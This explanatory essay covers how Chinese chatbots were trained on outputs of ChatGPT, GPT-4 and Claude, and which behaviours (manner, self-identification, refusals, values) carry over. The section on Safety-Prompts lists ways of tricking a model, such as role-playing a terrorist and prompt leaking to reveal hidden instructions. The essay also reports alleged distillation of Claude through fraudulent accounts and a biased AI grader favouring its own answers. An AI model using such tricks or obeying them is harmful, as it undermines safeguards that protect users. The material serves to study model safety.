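# Distillation from Western model outputs and the alignment of Chinese models

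## How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models to get smaller, cheaper versions. Chinese developers have also trained chatbots on answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, which are made by the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Some Chinese chatbots have identified themselves to users as ChatGPT or Claude.

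A US assistant's answers contain information, but they also reflect how it was trained to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately train their models to adopt a certain manner, decline certain requests and make certain judgements about what is harmful or fair, and researchers call this work alignment. When those behaviours appear in another company's model, the result is alignment transfer, whether or not that model is safe. How a model learns from another's answers partly explains which of these behaviours passed to Chinese models and how anyone can tell.

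### How a developer makes a chatbot

The first stage is pretraining. The developer takes a very large body of general text, much of it from the web, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) well from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues documents and does not hold a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from the US company Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then an act on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, and stopped.

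The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts, pairs each with the answer the assistant ought to give, and continues training on those pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, and part of their work went into a set of about 13,000 training prompts with written demonstrations, a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus.

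The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the answers scores that reproduce the rankings. In the usual set-up, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, to train the assistant on the reward model's scores. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

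Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to broader human values. A student model that copies such an assistant indirectly takes on those people's preferences.

A developer can also have a language model rank the answers instead of people, a method called AI feedback. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model produce all the labels for harmlessness by answering multiple-choice questions that asked it to choose between two answers. Developers use AI feedback mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs under a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human data is noisy but has little bias, whereas a model's grades are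 consistent but have a systematic bias that passes to any model trained on them.

### Distillation with and without the teacher's probabilities

The classical form of distillation predates chatbots and requires much more than a model's text output. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked on image and speech recognition at Google, argued that much of what a classifier has learned is in the probabilities it gives to the wrong labels. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far greater one than of being a carrot. So they trained a small network to match a large network's probabilities for every label. Because the wrong labels often have probabilities near zero, they first evened out the probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature. Two labels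 with scores of 5 and 0 get probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7% at temperature 1, and 73% and 27% at temperature 5.

Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A small network trained without regularisation made 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

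Nobody outside OpenAI can do quite this with ChatGPT, because it would take the model's full probabilities for every word at every position. Outsiders get text. Training on that text alone is outputs-only distillation, usually called black-box distillation in the technical literature. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a new variant, treats it as the practical reality for proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The basic method comes from machine translation. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) used a large translation model to translate the training sentences, then trained a small model on those translations as if they were correct. The best small model ran ten times faster than the large one with little loss of quality.

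Distilling a chatbot requires no special training method. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distillation formula becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning when the teacher's list of probabilities is reduced to the one word it actually wrote. The developer runs the same second stage as OpenAI did in 2022, but with answers from the teacher model instead of contractors. In the experiments in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), the student trained on 4,000 such answers alone, without access to the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data.

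Some more elaborate methods also need only text from the teacher. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a second network to tell the answers of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family from those of GPT-5-Chat. The harder the Qwen model's answers were to tell apart from GPT-5-Chat's, the higher its reward. They report that the student became comparable to its teacher on a set of chat prompts. However, the grader was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and a quality score does not measure whether the student also picked up the teacher's refusals or values.

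### What the training minimises

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to make one number small, the loss. For a single prompt and the teacher's answer to it, the loss is

loss = − Σ log p(next word | prompt, earlier words)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the word the teacher wrote, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over every word of the teacher's answer. The prompt's own words do not count. Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in pretraining, with the prompt masked out.

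Suppose a student model is fine-tuned on an example with the prompt "Who are you?" and the answer "I am a language model trained by OpenAI". If the student initially gives "OpenAI" a probability of 0.01 at that position, its loss on that word is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. If it gives each of the seven earlier words a probability of 0.9, their losses are about 0.1 each and 0.7 together, so "OpenAI" accounts for about 86% of the loss on the sentence. Training therefore pushes hardest on that word. The strength of the push on a word's raw score equals the gap between the student's probability and the target of 1, so when the probability of "OpenAI" reaches 0.9, the push has fallen from 0.99 to 0.1, and the loss on that word has also fallen to about 0.1. The student now names OpenAI as its maker nine times in ten, and the calculation is the same whether or not OpenAI made it.

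The same loss reproduces mixed habits, too. Imagine a borderline request to which the teacher begins "Sorry" nine times in ten and "Sure" once, and a developer who has collected many of its answers. The student's average loss on that opening word is 0.69 if it splits evenly between the two, 0.33 if it matches the teacher at 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.47 if it overshoots to 0.99 and 0.01. The lowest point is the teacher's own ratio, and this holds generally. Kim and Rush point out that the loss, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher, is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution and the student's. That quantity splits into two parts:

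average loss = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

H, the entropy, measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and the student cannot change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two agree. On the prompts in the training set, a lower loss therefore means a closer match. In practice, developers often collect one answer per prompt. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability* used settings that keep the teacher close to its most likely answer, and Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's single best sentence. If the teacher usually refuses, a student trained on such data would see only "Sorry" and would learn to refuse every time.

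The loss covers only the prompts that somebody chose to collect. A set of programming questions does not directly train the student's replies to "Who are you?" or to a request for a bomb recipe. Those replies can still change, since every prompt passes through the same weights, but the loss does not determine how much or in what direction. Lambert describes fine-tuning as acting on text close to the examples the model has seen, and he reports that RLHF carries over to new areas far better. Hinton's missing digit shows that a student can learn about cases outside its training set, but that student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a student trained on text does not have. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far identity, refusals or opinions spread from a few thousand answers.

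The student copies the teacher imperfectly even on the prompts chosen for training. During training it always continues the teacher's text, but afterwards it has to continue its own. One odd word can lead it into text unlike anything in the teacher's answers, where it is more likely to make another error. In imitation learning theory, such errors can grow with the square of the answer's length, though Lambert warns that for language models this formula is an analogy, not a guarantee.

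### Five behaviours under one word

"Alignment" is a loose word in arguments about Chinese models, and people who use it may have quite different things in mind.

A student model most easily copies its teacher's tone (warm or blunt, hedged or direct) and format (headings, numbered lists, bold type). Both appear in nearly every answer, whatever its subject, so nearly every training example pushes the student in the same direction. Students also learn them faster than substance. Van Duijn and colleagues cite research in which students matched a teacher's style but were less accurate on facts, a gap that usually showed only in targeted tests.

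Self-identification is a model's answer when a user asks which model it is or who made it. It depends on a few words in a few prompts, such as "OpenAI" above, so a model can easily acquire it by accident. A developer can also easily remove it by deleting the sentences that contain the name or adding a few hundred examples with the correct one. A model that names its maker correctly may therefore still have learned from ChatGPT.

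A student model learns refusals from a teacher's text only if somebody sent the teacher requests it declines and kept the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) asserts that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. The post offers no test of this, but the training loss makes it plausible for the activity the post describes, which targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. It is much less plausible for a set of everyday ChatGPT conversations with the refusals left in.

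Value judgements are positions on contested matters, such as whether an employer may read staff email or which of two groups has the better claim. A student model can pick them up from the wording of answers that never state an opinion outright. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the student can exaggerate its teacher's social biases, because machine-written data over-represents the majority view and leaves out rarer ones.

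A student model can also learn preferences from another model's grades. The developer has the student write its own answers, asks the US model to score or rank them, and trains the student on the results, as in AI feedback. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way, to grade answers against written criteria. The student's training data need not contain any of Claude's sentences, so a search for copied phrases could find nothing. Lambert notes, however, that in several studies language models preferred their own answers to those of other models, and a grader with that bias would reward answers that resemble its own.

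### Three routes from teacher to student

The simplest route is a shared dataset. Someone collects questions and answers from one of OpenAI's models, or conversations that users have saved from ChatGPT, and publishes them as an instruction dataset. Alpaca and ShareGPT are early, well-known examples. Any developer can download the file and train on it without an OpenAI account.

With direct queries, the developer chooses prompts to suit its needs and sends them to the teacher model. An article from The Economist, carried by Mint in February 2026, explains that US companies pay experts to write worked solutions and spend heavily on trial and error, while a copier can ask for the finished solution. Direct querying is also the method that draws accusations, since the terms of most commercial models forbid using their outputs to train a competitor. Anthropic's post alleges that three Chinese companies,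 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

Web contamination happens without anyone deciding to train on another model's answers. People paste chatbot answers into forums, blogs and code repositories, and developers then collect those pages for pretraining. In pretraining, the loss covers every word on the page. A base model that has read many pages of ChatGPT's self-introductions might give "OpenAI" a probability of 0.3 after "I am a language model trained by", before any fine-tuning. Its loss on the example above would then start at 1.2 instead of 4.6. This can happen to a developer in any country, including one that has never used a distillation dataset.

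Any of the three routes can lead a Chinese model to output "I am ChatGPT", and each leaves different evidence. Anyone can search a published dataset for refusals and for OpenAI's name. Direct queries leave records on the servers of the company that answered them, and outsiders see only what that company chooses to show. Web contamination leaves evidence in the pretraining text, which developers seldom publish.

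## Chinese training sets built from ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers

People who publish a training set usually state in its paper or on its repository page which model wrote the answers. These statements are the most direct evidence that Chinese chatbots learned from American ones, at least for projects that work in the open. Most of the early Chinese sets follow a method that researchers in the United States developed between December 2022 and March 2023.

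### From 175 seed tasks to a training set

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write most of its own training examples. The researchers first wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with a worked example. A program then put eight tasks in a prompt, six written by humans and two generated earlier by the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, continued the list with new tasks. In later prompts it wrote an answer to each task, along with any input the task needed, such as a paragraph to summarise. For tasks with a short list of possible answers, GPT-3 picked the answer first and wrote an input to fit, because it favoured one answer when it wrote the input first. For a grammar-checking task, for example, it usually wrote sentences with no errors.

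The program then removed near-duplicates. It compared each new task with every earlier one using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order, and kept the task only if every score was below 0.7. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five words out of six and score 0.83, so the program would drop whichever came later. It also dropped tasks that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. The program added the remaining tasks to the collection and repeated the cycle until the researchers had 52,445 tasks with 82,439 worked examples.

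Much of this data was wrong. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples and found that 58% had an acceptable answer and only 54% were sound in every part. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score, here on a scale of 100, from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that even faulty examples tend to have the right format, which is useful guidance for a model that otherwise rambles.

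GPT-3 was both teacher and student in that experiment, and OpenAI had not trained it to behave as an assistant, so it had no refusals or polite manner to pass on. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford kept the 175 seed tasks but sent the prompts to text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model that OpenAI had already aligned. They collected 52,000 examples for less than $500 and fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them in three hours for less than $100.

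Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, were short. Taori and colleagues did not claim that Alpaca had also learned its teacher's safety behavior, and they wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures. They prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models.

The other model recipe, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities. Instead of using seed tasks, they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. They converted the web pages to plain text, removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples, and split long conversations to fit the model's context window. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the conversations, computing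 the loss only on ChatGPT's replies.

Conversations from ShareGPT contain whatever real users asked, including follow-up questions, jokes and probably some requests that ChatGPT declined. They may also show ChatGPT introducing itself. LMSYS warned that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately. The group published Vicuna's code and weights but said it had no plan to release the conversations, so outsiders could not check how many contained refusals or OpenAI's name.

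### Chinese questions, American answers

The code repository for BELLE, a Chinese adaptation of Alpaca, dates from 17 March 2023, four days after Stanford announced Alpaca. Ecosyste.ms' software directory *awesome-llama* lists the repository's owner as Ke Technologies, which publishes code under the name of the Chinese estate agency Lianjia. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) explain in *BELLE* that Alpaca's seed tasks were all in English and that the model did relatively poorly in Chinese. They supplied 175 Chinese seed tasks and generated the rest with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned only on ChatGPT's data, starting with 183,536 examples.

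The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists later BELLE files of about 520,000, 917,000, 2 million and 3.5 million examples. It also lists 400,000 role-play dialogues and 800,000 longer conversations, all of which ChatGPT wrote "without rigorous validation". In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (2023), BELLE's developers tested how much the size of the training set mattered. They also used ChatGPT's answers, corrected by human annotators, as the answer key, so a BELLE model's score depended partly on how closely its answers matched ChatGPT's.

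BELLE did not fully inherit ChatGPT's safety behaviour. Ji and colleagues report that it cannot reliably recognise harmful instructions and so produces harmful text, which is one reason they restrict the project to research. The weakness is unsurprising, since BELLE's seeds were meant to improve its Chinese, not to elicit refusals from ChatGPT.

Sources disagree about which model generated the answers in BELLE, a public dataset. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023) names text-davinci-003, but the project's own repository, which is the better authority, names ChatGPT. The difference matters for alignment because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be considerably more cautious than text-davinci-003, as a Tsinghua University test described below found.

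The best-documented Chinese training set built from GPT-4 answers comes from *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers. They started with Alpaca's 52,000 tasks, which text-davinci-003 had generated from 175 English seed tasks. ChatGPT translated the tasks into Chinese, and GPT-4 answered them in Chinese. In a test that GPT-4 itself judged, its English answers, translated into Chinese, scored higher than its answers to Chinese questions. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 was trained on much more English than Chinese.

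Other projects recombined these sets. Another survey, *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), reports that Luotuo's developers trained it on a Chinese translation of Alpaca's data and on Guanaco, a multilingual set. It also reports that Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca's developers pretrained LLaMA further on Chinese text before tuning it on Chinese instruction datasets. *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025) describes a public file of nearly 700,000 examples that merges about 500,000 from BELLE with Guanaco, whose 534,530 samples cost $6,000 to generate. Firefly, a collection of 1.65 million Chinese examples, includes couplets and classical poems as well as half a million BELLE examples, which contain ChatGPT's answers.

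Fudan University's MOSS project addressed alignment the most explicitly. The conversations for an early version, MOSS-002, cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three criteria Anthropic researchers proposed for assistants in 2021. The Fudan team generated them with the Self-Instruct method, so a model wrote the harmlessness examples too. For the next version, the team combined data from 100,000 uses of MOSS-002 in public testing with text from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Kun* (2024), a paper on Chinese instruction data, cites the MOSS report as *Training conversational language models from synthetic data*.

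*Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024), a survey in Chinese, gives the sizes of several of the larger collections. ChatGPT_corpus has 3.27 million Chinese dialogues from GPT-3.5-turbo and is second in size only to BELLE's largest file. UltraChat, from a Tsinghua group, has 1.47 million conversations, in which one copy of ChatGPT wrote the user's side and another wrote the assistant's.

| Dataset | Size | Teacher | Language | Purpose |
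|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 data, Chinese half | 52,000 answers | GPT-4 | Chinese | Build a Chinese assistant on LLaMA; test transfer between languages |
| BELLE | 183,536 examples at first; largest later file about 3.5 million | ChatGPT | Chinese | Improve on Alpaca in Chinese |
| MOSS series | About 1 million | GPT-3.5-turbo for the third version | Chinese and English | Train a conversational model, with harmlessness data |
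| ChatGPT_corpus | 3.27 million dialogues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Chinese | Chatbots, customer service, sentiment analysis |
| UltraChat | 1.47 million dialogues | ChatGPT | English | Train a general chat model |

The sizes cannot simply be added up. Some count single questions and others whole conversations, and a later collection may contain an earlier one.

Some Chinese developers were dissatisfied with translated American data. *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (2023) criticised another project for translating English instructions without allowing for translation errors or cultural gaps. Its compilers built most of their own set from Chinese material already on the web, checked it by hand, and added separate data on values in the Chinese-speaking world. *An Empirical Study* counts about 3,000 examples of values shared across that world, along with others on regional values, but it also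 counts about 67,000 translated instructions in the same collection. The compilers evidently thought they could translate general tasks but had to supply data on values themselves.

The licences on these files do not settle whether a company may use them. Stanford treated OpenAI's terms as a reason to ban commercial use. *Training Data for Large Language Model* lists BELLE's datasets and ChatGPT_corpus under GPL-3.0, a software licence that permits commercial use, but BELLE's own page restricts the project to research. OpenAI's terms bind its account holders, and someone who only downloads the files may never have agreed to them.

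### ChatGPT's answers to Chinese safety questions

Safety-Prompts, from another Tsinghua group, pairs requests that an assistant should handle carefully with ChatGPT's replies. A developer who fine-tunes a model on it is deliberately copying the results of OpenAI's safety training.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, listed 14 kinds of risk. Eight are topics, including insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm and mental health. The other six are ways of tricking a model, such as telling it to play a terrorist or asking for a list of gambling sites, supposedly to block them. The group then had crowd-workers write about 8,900 Chinese test prompts, and paid double for any prompt that drew an unsafe answer.

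To turn the hand-written prompts into a training set, the group used a version of the Self-Instruct method. They put three of the prompts in a template and had GPT-3.5-turbo write similar prompts, which it then answered. They published 100,000 pairs: 10,000 for each of seven subjects and 5,000 for each of the six tricks. Chinese researchers chose what counted as a risk and wrote the first examples, but the replies came from a model that OpenAI had trained to follow its own view of what to refuse and how to word a refusal.

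The missing eighth subject is "Sensitive Topics", which the paper describes as controversial matters, especially politics. The group had 947 test prompts on it, more than on any other subject except ethics, but postponed the release of the larger set and gave no reason. A developer who used the published file would have got ChatGPT's replies about theft, self-harm and sexism, but not the set's questions and answers on politics, so any political caution in the resulting model would have to come from somewhere else.

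The file could also teach a model to say that OpenAI trained it. It contains 5,000 examples of "prompt leaking", one of the six tricks, in which the user tries to make the assistant reveal its hidden instructions. In the paper's illustration of this trick, ChatGPT introduces itself as a large language model trained by OpenAI and adds that its knowledge stops in September 2021. Any similar replies among the 5,000 examples would train a student model to introduce itself the same way.

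Sun and colleagues offer the replies as a reference for safe answers and predict that models tuned on the dataset will show "quite significant and comprehensive safety improvement". The paper does not test this by tuning a model on the dataset. They report that about 1.6% of ChatGPT's answers are unsafe, which would mean about 1,600 unsafe examples if the rate held across the whole dataset.

Their test of 15 existing models gives indirect evidence about BELLE. Each model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge considered safe, averaged over the 14 categories.

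| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.4 |
| ChatGLM, 130 billion parameters | 96.9 |
| BELLE, 7 billion parameters | 86.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.8 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 41.7 |

BELLE's developers started from Bloomz, a relative of BLOOM that already had some instruction training, and fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's answers. The 44-point gap between BELLE and BLOOM suggests that answers to mostly ordinary questions passed on some of ChatGPT's caution, though Bloomz's earlier instruction training must account for part of the gap. The result also fits the developers' complaint about harmful instructions, since BELLE still gave unsafe answers about eight times as often as ChatGPT.

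The group used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, as the judge in this test because ChatGPT sometimes refused to grade material about safety. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with OpenAI's idea of a safe answer, which favours ChatGPT and anything trained to resemble it.

### GPT-4 as the judge

UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the largest early set of AI feedback, consists of GPT-4's grades for answers from a range of models. Most of the researchers were at Tsinghua, with co-authors at Tencent, Ping An Technology and ModelBest, a Chinese AI start-up. They wanted to give open models the kind of preference data that large companies collect from people, without paying people to produce it.

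UltraFeedback uses 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 from UltraChat. Four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction. The pool contained GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, open models such as Meta's Llama 2, and several models trained on the output of OpenAI's models, including Alpaca and Vicuna. The researchers included weak and strong models from the same family so that a particular writing style would not always go with good answers.

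GPT-4 then graded the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on each of four qualities: following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means that a model expresses doubt when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The Tsinghua researchers wrote a description of what each grade meant and required GPT-4 to give a reason for every grade. GPT-4 graded 255,864 answers on each quality. With four models drawn from 17, it would be grading one of its own answers on about 24% of the instructions. Lambert's warning that models tend to prefer their own writing applies to those cases.

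Four answers make six pairs, or about 384,000 over the whole set. The published count is 340,025, presumably because pairs with equal grades show no preference and were left out. The remaining pairs can train a reward model to score the higher-graded answer above the other, just as human rankings would.

A simpler version is common. The 2024 paper *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* describes how the developers of Zephyr, a chat model from the US company Hugging Face, cut UltraFeedback down to one pair of answers per instruction. They kept the answer GPT-4 graded highest as the good example and picked one of the other three at random as the bad one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the assistant on these pairs, without a separate reward model, by making the good answer more probable relative to the bad one. The paper calls this "a distillation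 setting" because models wrote the answers and GPT-4 graded them.

GPT-4's choice of the better answer seems to matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reached this conclusion by comparing models trained on three subsets of UltraFeedback, whose answers came from the highest-scoring, middle-scoring and lowest-scoring models. A student model can therefore learn GPT-4's preferences from pairs of mediocre answers, neither of which GPT-4 wrote.

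To compare GPT-4's preferences with people's, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers, calling each a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4's judgments matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. The students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time, so GPT-4 was about as close to each of them as they were to one another. GPT-4 matched the students' majority judgment 68.6% of the time.

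Judges can agree closely on average and still differ consistently in their preferences. UltraFeedback compared its trained model with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on questions from UltraChat, with people, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet judging the same answers. People preferred the new model 46.3% of the time, GPT-4 61.0%, and Claude 3 Sonnet 73.5%. The model had been trained to produce answers GPT-4 would rate highly, so GPT-4 would be expected to favor it more than people did if it had learned GPT-4's preferences in particular. Claude 3's even higher figure suggests that the two American assistants share some of those preferences. The samples were small, though, with 266 pairs across three test sets in the human comparison.

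UltraFeedback does not directly teach refusals, because Cui and colleagues deliberately left out conversations about safety. They warned that models trained on the data could still produce toxic or unethical text if someone set out to provoke it. Using UltraFeedback therefore does not prove that a model took its safety rules from GPT-4. The data can transfer GPT-4's view of what makes an answer honest or helpful, along with any preference GPT-4 has for length or a certain style.

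Researchers outside China have also used the dataset. Zephyr's developers used it within weeks of its publication, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to collect such data, still uses the original as a baseline. Training on the original raised a base model's average score on four standard tests from 0.506 to 0.542.

### What companies have disclosed

Almost all of this evidence concerns universities and open projects. BELLE is an exception because it belongs to a company, but its developers published it for research and it was not the company's main business. Staff at Tencent and Ping An co-wrote UltraFeedback, so they knew the method, but this does not show that either firm trained a product on the data. ChatGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu and a Tsinghua laboratory, nearly matched ChatGPT in the safety test, but that score alone does not show whether its developers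 copied ChatGPT, wrote their own safety data or did both.

Public datasets don't come with a record of who trained on them, and technical reports are a poor way to find out whether Alibaba, Moonshot AI or another company did. Each company decides what its report includes, and OpenAI's terms give a company with an OpenAI account good reason not to name ChatGPT as a teacher. If a report omits synthetic data, or mentions it without naming the model that wrote it, the company may or may not have trained on one of these datasets.

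In December 2023 The Verge, a US technology news site, published the fullest account of such use of OpenAI's technology by a large Chinese company, based on leaked internal documents from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It reported that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's technology in nearly every phase of developing its own language model, under the code name Project Seed, including training and evaluation. It also reported that staff had discussed how to disguise the evidence.

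ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data to annotate the model early in the project and had removed that data from its training set around the middle of 2023. It also said Microsoft had licensed it to use the GPT models. OpenAI said that ByteDance's use of its service had been minimal, but suspended the company's account while it investigated.

The two accounts agree that GPT output went into the early development of a major commercial model, but disagree about how much was used and for how long. "Annotate" could mean that GPT wrote example answers, or that it labelled and graded text from elsewhere, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. In the second case, ByteDance's model might have learned mainly GPT's preferences. Removing the data would keep it out of later models trained from scratch, but would not change a model already trained on it.

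## Training experiments on what a student model copies

A published dataset shows which answers a developer could have used, but not what a model learned from them. To find that out, researchers choose the teacher themselves, collect its answers, and test the student before and after training on them. Most use smaller models than those Chinese companies sell, but they know exactly which answers they trained the student on.

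### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models to imitate ChatGPT on the same kind of data as Vicuna. The data contained about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a corpus that compares ChatGPT's writing with people's, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, each trained on portions of this data ranging from 300,000 to 150 million tokens.

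About 70 paid crowd-workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Ratings soon stopped improving with more training data but kept improving with a larger base model.

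The students looked much worse on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA 7B scored 17 before training and 10 after. LLaMA 13B fell from 20 to 15, and ChatGPT scored 31. The students also did no better than their base models on a general-knowledge exam or a programming test.

The crowd-workers had mostly been judging style. To measure stylistic similarity, the Berkeley group compared each student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. They also compared two of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity because its answers vary.

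| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The students picked up the tone first. It had reached 99% after 20 million tokens, when they were still writing lists only half as often as they should. One student, asked about a technique in reinforcement learning, wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but nearly everything in its answer was wrong.

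Gudibande and colleagues also tested whether students take on ChatGPT's caution. They prompted the models with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into offensive language, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity rater. Students trained on more ChatGPT data wrote less toxic text, and the group reports that they learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. The group had filtered its ShareGPT data for duplicates and language but not for refusals, so the data presumably included some. But the comparison is with raw base models, and training on polite conversation from almost any source might have lowered the score. The test also measured offensive language, not whether a model would help someone commit a crime.

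The study's finding about style has held up better than its pessimism about ability, because targeted data improved the student model where general conversation had not. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap to ChatGPT. They also expected that a company with an equally capable base model could easily copy a rival's persona and behaviour.

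Chinese developers now have far stronger base models than LLaMA 13B, and they can choose their prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that, in the company's own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and software tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns against Claude had collected. Anthropic has an interest in this claim and gives no scores, but the claim fits the result from the 6,000 targeted questions.

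### When fine-tuning sets a model's opinions

Opinions are harder to measure than lists or test scores, because a model's answers may favor a side without stating it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stance of models' answers during training. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models, each on one of two datasets: WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca's data.

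The researchers saved a copy of the model every few hundred training steps and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca's data, its probability of a neutral answer barely changed (0.01), while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These changes match the most common stances in the datasets, though neither dataset was compiled to teach opinions. Among the examples close to the test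 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies. That is plausible, but WildChat and Alpaca differ in their questions as well as their teacher models, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the neutrality.

They then continued training on people's or models' preferences, as most developers do. One of their preference datasets was UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 graded, and they tried three training methods, including DPO. They conclude that this stage causes minimal or no drift in values. This slightly overstates the result, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, but most changes were much smaller than those from fine-tuning.

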